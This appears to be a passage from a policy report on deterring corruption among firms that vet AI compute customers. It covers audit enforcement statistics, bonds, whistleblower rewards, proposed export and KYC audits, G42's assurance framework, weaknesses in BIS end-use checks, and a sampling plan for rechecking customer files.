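A severe law deters little if authorities rarely use it. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the PCAOB's enforcement actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025. Of the 2025 actions, 33 concerned the performance of an audit, with penalties of $17.6 million, about half the previous year's $35.5 million.

The total halved partly because 2024 included a single penalty of $25 million. The other penalties that year came to about $10.5 million. The largest penalty in 2025 was $3 million, but the median penalty for a firm rose from $60,000 to $175,000, and the 2025 total was above the average for 2020 to 2024.

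The timing is more worrying for anyone who relies on deterrence. The board completed only five of the 33 audit cases after Erica Williams left as chair in July 2025, and more than 98 percent of the year's penalties came before she left. The SEC also started fewer accounting and auditing cases, with ten in 2025 compared with 31 in 2024, according to Slack-Jorgensen (2026), in *SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Drop Sharply in 2025*. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* reported that the SEC's monetary sanctions in cases against auditors fell from $16.5 million to $230,000.

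Five months under new leadership is a short time in which to judge a new policy. The PCAOB announced five specialized enforcement units in November 2026, which may lead to more cases. But in July it decided to name fewer audited companies in its settlements and to stop routinely requiring settling firms to promise not to deny the findings. Settling probably does less damage to a firm's reputation if the firm can publicly dispute the findings afterward.

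These sums are small compared with the bribes considered earlier. Under the deterrence condition, a $175,000 penalty with a 20 percent chance of detection outweighs a gain of up to $35,000. That might be enough to make an auditor finish a checklist, but it would not stop an intermediary from selling a pass for $2 million.

### Firms too small to pay

Larger fines have little effect on a firm that can't pay them, so a regulator could require a surety bond. Another company, the surety, promises to pay the government up to a fixed amount if the intermediary breaks the rules, and then tries to recover the money from the intermediary. Medicare has required many suppliers of medical equipment to post a $50,000 bond.

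A bond guarantees that the government gets its money, but it deters the intermediary only if the surety can recover its loss from the intermediary. A firm with $3 million in assets and a $10 million bond still has only $3 million to lose, unless its owners pledge their own property. Sureties often demand such pledges. They also vet firms before accepting them, which gives the government a second opinion on the applicant. However, the cost of a bond may shut out small, honest firms.

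Insurance is less useful against corruption, because liability policies normally exclude deliberate fraud. It can cover honest mistakes and some carelessness, and an insurer may charge a firm more if it keeps poor files. But an insured firm has less reason to be careful, so the policy should make the firm pay a substantial share of each loss.

The regulator could instead hold back part of every fee in an account. If it kept $500 for each of 10,000 customers a year, the account would hold $15 million after three years, more than the $10 million penalty in the earlier example. A firm that stayed honest would get each year's money back later, with interest. New firms would start with an empty account, so they could begin with customers who rent only a few chips.

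Taking away Borgers's license worked quickly, but the SEC's order left more than 170 listed companies searching for a new auditor. Closing a compute intermediary could similarly leave 10,000 customers without a valid pass. If only two or three firms did all the vetting, the government might hesitate to close any of them. Regulators suspended PwC's consulting unit from some work in one state for two years, while the rest of the firm kept operating. A compute regulator could make the threat of closure credible by arranging in advance for other intermediaries to take over the files, and by keeping old passes valid for a few months while those intermediaries repeat the checks.

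Unlike fines and bonds, rewards for whistleblowers can help the government find out about the sale. An analyst inside the intermediary can see data that the government agreed not to see. In a 2010 study of large American corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of cases in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care, and whistleblowers there can often claim a share of the money recovered under the False Claims Act. Health-care fraud may also be easier for employees to notice, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

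A reward also makes collusion more expensive. If selling a pass carries a $10 million fine and the first person to report it gets 15 percent, each colleague who knows could collect $1.5 million by reporting first. Keeping two of them quiet might cost the seller $3 million, more than the $2 million bribe. A seller who tells nobody avoids this cost, which is a reason to require two randomly chosen analysts to approve every large customer.

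The government would have to pay whistleblowers from a standing fund, because a share of a fine that a bankrupt firm never pays is worth nothing. It would also have to protect customers' privacy. An analyst who copies a hundred ownership files to prove that one was wrongly passed exposes 99 innocent customers. The statute could let whistleblowers give a court the file numbers and describe what they saw, and leave it to the judge to open the sealed copies.

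## Designs proposed for compute customers and the state's capacity to run them

Researchers have started designing ways to apply some of these methods to AI chips and the companies that use them. Two of the designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Nobody has tried either, so their costs and detection rates are estimates.

### Private auditors for exported chips

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, March 2026) proposes requiring importers of AI chips to hire a private auditor. The auditor would check that the chips stay with their declared user and do not end up in a forbidden country. The Bureau of Industry and Security would accredit the auditors, approve their audit plans and penalize any auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Large accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups could apply for accreditation.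 The bureau could make the audit a condition of an export license, or exempt importers with an accredited auditor from needing a license.

The basic method is a random visit to the data center. The auditor compares the number of servers with the number it expected and examines a few closely. It tells the bureau if it finds evidence of a violation. The auditor could keep most of its records in its own files, so the government would receive little more than conclusions.

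Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 visits a month for every million chips, with more frequent visits to larger sites, would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price, and call this an upper bound because auditors would look for cheaper methods. That is about $3,000 per visit, which would not pay for much travel or many hours in the server room.

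The number of visits needed depends on how widely the chips are spread. If a million chips sit in 180 data centers of equal size, 70 visits a month reach 39 percent of the sites. The chance of visiting a particular site at least once in six months is then

1 − (1 − 0.39)^6 = 95 percent

If the same chips sit in 1,000 small data centers, 70 visits reach only 7 percent of the sites each month, and the chance falls to 35 percent. Smugglers also don't choose chips at random, and can take them from small sites if they know that auditors concentrate on large ones. A visit does not always reveal missing chips, as the replica servers in the 2026 smuggling indictment suggest.

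Counting servers also does not show who uses them over the internet. All of Speedmatrix's chips could have been in their racks in Johor while Alibaba reportedly had access to them. An auditor of compute customers would need to see contracts and payment records too.

The importer hires the auditor, so the plan has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's audits before the reform. Competition between auditors should lower the price, but some importers will prefer whichever auditor finds the fewest problems. The bureau could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool, though this would reduce the competition that makes the plan cheap.

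Aarne and Grunewald estimate, "with high uncertainty", that three officials could start the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. They point out that the bureau already does similar work in a program for approved foreign companies, where it vets the companies, reads their periodic reports, coordinates visits and revokes approvals.

In the second proposal, Avellar and Grunewald describe two other ways to check a chip's location that reveal almost nothing about customers. The bureau could pick a chip at random by serial number and require its owner to ship it to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Or trusted servers at known locations could send a signal to a chip and time its reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. They estimate that a network of these servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They warn that an evader could manipulate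 the timing, and neither check shows who is renting the chip.

### Audits of customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of exporters' KYC checks. The exporter, or an accredited auditor working for it, would collect the customer's ownership chart, the names of its directors, its intended use of the chips and the address where they will run. It would screen these against five government lists and resolve any warning signs.

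An accredited auditor, or accredited screening software, would then produce a report in a standard format. The report would name the customer and its owners, give the screening results and rate the risk as low, medium or high. The exporter would upload it to a website run by the bureau. A program there would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records, and flag any customer without a report. Officials would read every high-risk report.

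Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a dishonest exporter can leave a customer large enough to need an audit out of its reports. This comparison matters because a shipping record gives the bureau a second source.

They rate the audit's effectiveness as "medium", meaning a sophisticated evader could find a way around it, and say they based their ratings on judgment rather than tests. They also rate the audit "not invasive", because it uses information that is public or that the company already reports. A customer whose owners want to stay private may disagree, since the government would receive the ownership details that an intermediary is supposed to keep from it.

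If the bureau received only conclusions, the auditor would keep the report and send the bureau the date, a code number for the customer, the exact question, a yes-or-no answer, and a hash of the file. Cleared inspectors could read the high-risk files at the auditor's office.

Searching for missing reports would require a new source of data, because renting computing hours, unlike shipping chips across a border, leaves no customs record. Compute providers would have to send the bureau a code number from their billing systems for every customer above a certain size, and the bureau would check that each number had a pass.

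The bureau could not check a customer's owners against its own intelligence, or notice that the same shareholder held shares in ten customers of ten different intermediaries. The intermediaries could look for shared owners by comparing coded names with each other, but checking owners against secret intelligence would still require an inspector with a security clearance.

So far the Bureau of Industry and Security has asked for names where it is most worried. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip sales to China and Macau, requires exporters to list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one. The bureau also promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of what exporters certify. It may therefore be more willing to accept a yes without a name for a university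 in Canada than for a new company in Singapore with a Chinese investor.

### Adding up the computing power

The third part of the September proposal that bears on customers is an audit of how much computing power a provider has supplied to each of them. Avellar and Grunewald measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs:

compute used = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

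Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a customer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. At 40 percent utilization, the customer has used

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

If the provider can't measure utilization, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from the electricity the chips draw. If it assumes 30 percent and the true figure is 50 percent, the total will be 40 percent too low.

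The provider then adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. A data center with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the provider billed 6 million, but the reports on individual customers add up to only 5.5 million. The missing half million hours equal almost 700 chips running all month, so the auditor should ask who used them.

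This comparison detects a customer who is missing from one set of records, but the provider keeps both sets and could leave a customer out of both. In the example, a dishonest provider could claim that the chips were idle for the 1.2 million hours it did not bill. An auditor could test this claim with readings from the power company's meter, because busy chips draw far more electricity than idle ones.

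A customer can also avoid attention by splitting its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. One intermediary could instead collect the totals from all providers under coded customer names, add them up by parent company, and tell the government only whether any group is over a limit. Holding all these totals would make the intermediary an even more attractive target for thieves.

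Avellar and Grunewald presented these audits as a tool the government could use if it later began to regulate cloud access. The November 2026 rule has made the question urgent, but its threshold is set in computing capacity rather than in FLOP, which measure the total work done over time. For example, 760 H100s running for a week do about as much work as 15 running for a year, but only the 760 would exceed the threshold.

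An audit for the November rule should therefore record the peak combined capacity that companies from the listed countries had at each data center or group of linked data centers. An intermediary could calculate this from the customer files and allocation logs, and report one answer per data center. An answer of "below the threshold" would not distinguish a data center at 5 percent of the limit from one at 99 percent. The government could ask for a rough band, such as "under half" or "over half", to decide where to look more often without learning any customer's usage.

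### G42's assurance framework

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wants to build the checks into the data center. It has announced its "intent" to develop a framework that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It plans to track computing use cryptographically. The chips would run in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with screened staff, restricted access and constant logging. Avellar and Grunewald's paper described the framework as still under development.

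The framework would apparently give the United States much more than a yes-or-no answer about compliance. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters, according to a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. G42 hopes partner countries will copy the design, but other companies' customers might not accept that much transparency.

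Little is known about how independent the checks would be. G42 would operate the systems that report on G42, and its announcement names no outside auditor. G42 says it developed the Regulated Technology Environment under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release carried by AAP, describes the environment as "pioneered by G42" and approved under US government guidelines. Government approval is some evidence that the design is sound, but it does not show how the system works in practice. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads*, an article on a small trade site, reports that the public record contains no independent, standardized results for G42's controls.

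Automatic records can be accurate and still mislead, as the donor cars in Mexico City showed. A log at G42 could accurately record that an authorized account used the chips without showing that the company behind the account was a front. An outside auditor could test for this by opening covert accounts and rechecking some customers.

The US government could most easily demand such an auditor as a condition of an export license, but it has loosened the license requirement for the UAE. In July 2026 it allowed UAE government agencies and two AI companies based there to receive advanced chips without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (2026). The two companies must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their status. The bureau considers an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track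 record", so it could ask for an independent audit if they apply.

### One export in ten thousand

Most of these plans depend on the Bureau of Industry and Security to approve auditors, read reports and act on violations. Two 2026 audits examined how well the bureau does a similar job, end-use checks on exported goods. In these checks, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it is legitimate and, if the goods have arrived, that it still has them and uses them as promised.

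The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) that the bureau selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 for a visit after delivery. In 2024 the share was 0.0097 percent, or about one export in 10,300. This figure makes coverage look worse than it is, because the total includes ordinary goods and the bureau tries to select the riskiest shipments, but a smuggler still has little to fear from a routine visit.

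The bureau also failed to finish many of the checks it had selected. The inspector general found 99 of the 642 still open in the bureau's computer system. Nobody had made the visit in 23 of these cases, which involved goods worth $1.75 million. Officials had made most of the other 76 visits, but staff had not submitted the results within the required five or ten days, and half of those files stayed open for more than a year. In 13 cases, Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results were missing from the bureau's watch list. Managers learned about the overdue checks only from the audit, partly because the system cannot send reminders.

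The bureau accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also blamed weaknesses on the previous administration.

A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had reported on checks related to Russia and Belarus in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026). The office reviewed 157 files and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the central system. Staff later supplied documents for 79 of them but could find nothing for seven, not even the official's report of the visit. Supervisors had sometimes approved a result without seeing the photographs or shipping papers behind it. The bureau's files would have failed the kind of inspection that it might one day carry out on an intermediary.

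Staff also chose their targets in different ways. One searched shipments up to a year old, while another went back five years. Most of those interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main guide to selecting targets. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had reported similar problems in 2020.

The most serious finding for deterrence is that seven of the 38 checks that found signs of a violation did not lead to a preliminary investigation. Suppose a regulator of compute intermediaries rechecks 20 percent of files and recognizes every false pass among them, but does not follow up on the same share of its findings. The chance that a sold pass leads to a penalty falls from 20 to about 16 percent, and the penalty needed to deter a $2 million sale rises from $10 million to about $12.3 million.

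The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which may help, although Avellar and Grunewald doubt that it would fully close the gap. Private auditors could take over much of the fieldwork, but government staff would still have to notice overdue reports and decide how to respond to bad ones.

### A year of checks on one intermediary

Suppose an intermediary vets 2,000 customers a year, 200 of whom rent chips on a large scale, and the regulator can afford 20 covert tests and 200 rechecks.

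It begins with the covert tests, sending in 20 invented customers who should all fail. An intermediary that misses 30 percent of ineligible customers will pass at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.7^20 = 99.9 percent

This very reliably finds an error but is a poor way to judge the intermediary, because a careful one that misses 10 percent also has an 88 percent chance of passing at least one. The regulator needs a higher threshold. Calling an intermediary lax after four or more false passes would identify 89 percent of those that miss 30 percent, but would also wrongly label 13 percent of the careful ones.

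With 40 tests and a threshold of eight false passes, these figures improve to 94 and 4 percent. To save money, the regulator could start with 20 tests and send the other 20 only if the first round produces three or more false passes. About two-thirds of careful intermediaries would then avoid the second round, compared with about 4 percent of lax ones.

The regulator learns little about corruption from the covert tests, so it uses its 200 rechecks to look for passes that the intermediary has sold. If the intermediary has sold five, a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 files has only a 41 percent chance of including at least one.

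The regulator can get much better at catching passes sold to large customers, without checking more files, by rechecking 100 of the 200 large customers and 100 of the other 1,800. The chance of including at least one of the five sold passes rises to 97 percent if all five went to large customers, but falls to 25 percent if they all went to small ones.

Even when the sample includes a false pass, the second check may miss it, because a customer that paid for a pass has probably prepared its papers well. The last two columns of the table show the chance of detecting at least one of the five false passes, depending on how good the second check is.

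| Sample of 200 files | Includes at least one sold pass | Recognizes at least one, if the check spots 60 percent of false passes | Recognizes at least one, if it spots 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all customers | 41 percent | 27 percent | 10 percent |
| Half of the large customers, all five among them | 97 percent | 83 percent | 41 percent |
| Half of the large customers, all five among the small ones | 25 percent | 16 percent | 5 percent |

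If the regulator only reads the intermediary's working papers, the chance could be close to zero even in the second row, because a corrupt intermediary can make a favored client's file look perfect. The second reviewer has to check other sources, such as the customer's bank account, the company register and the provider's usage logs. If a small design studio runs 700 chips day and night, the logs may look suspicious even when the ownership chart doesn't.

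One detected false pass may be an honest mistake, but two or more among the largest customers would be much more suspicious. Even if all five false passes went to large customers and the second check detects 60 percent of false passes, the regulator has only a 47 percent chance of detecting two or more in the same year.

The chance of detecting one particular sale to a large customer is half of 60 percent, or 30 percent, so a penalty of about $6.7 million would outweigh a $2 million bribe. For a small customer the chance is only 3.3 percent, and outweighing the same bribe would take a penalty of $60 million. But a customer renting 20 chips is unlikely to pay $2 million for a pass. If it would pay $50,000, a penalty of $1.5 million would be enough.

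If a blacklisted company rented through 50 small fronts instead, the 100 rechecks of small customers would have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one of those fronts. The regulator should avoid publishing the exact size that counts as large, because customers would then order just below it.

At $10,000 per recheck, as in the earlier example, the 200 rechecks would cost $2 million. If each covert test costs $20,000, the whole program would cost $2.4 million, or $1,200 per customer. That is about a quarter of the $5,000 an intermediary might earn from each customer. A levy could pay for it, although the smallest customers should probably pay less than the large ones, because the regulator rechecks half of the large ones every year. Large customers would also give up more privacy, because a second firm would read their papers every other year on average.

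If other intermediaries do the rechecks, government staff mainly run the covert tests and handle the disagreements. If the second check wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound passes, 200 rechecks will produce about four false alarms, along with any real detections. That is a small caseload, but somebody has to settle each case, and the bureau left dozens of similar files open for more than a year. The regulator could publish how many of its 220 planned checks it had completed, how many were overdue and how many bad results had led to action, without identifying any customer.
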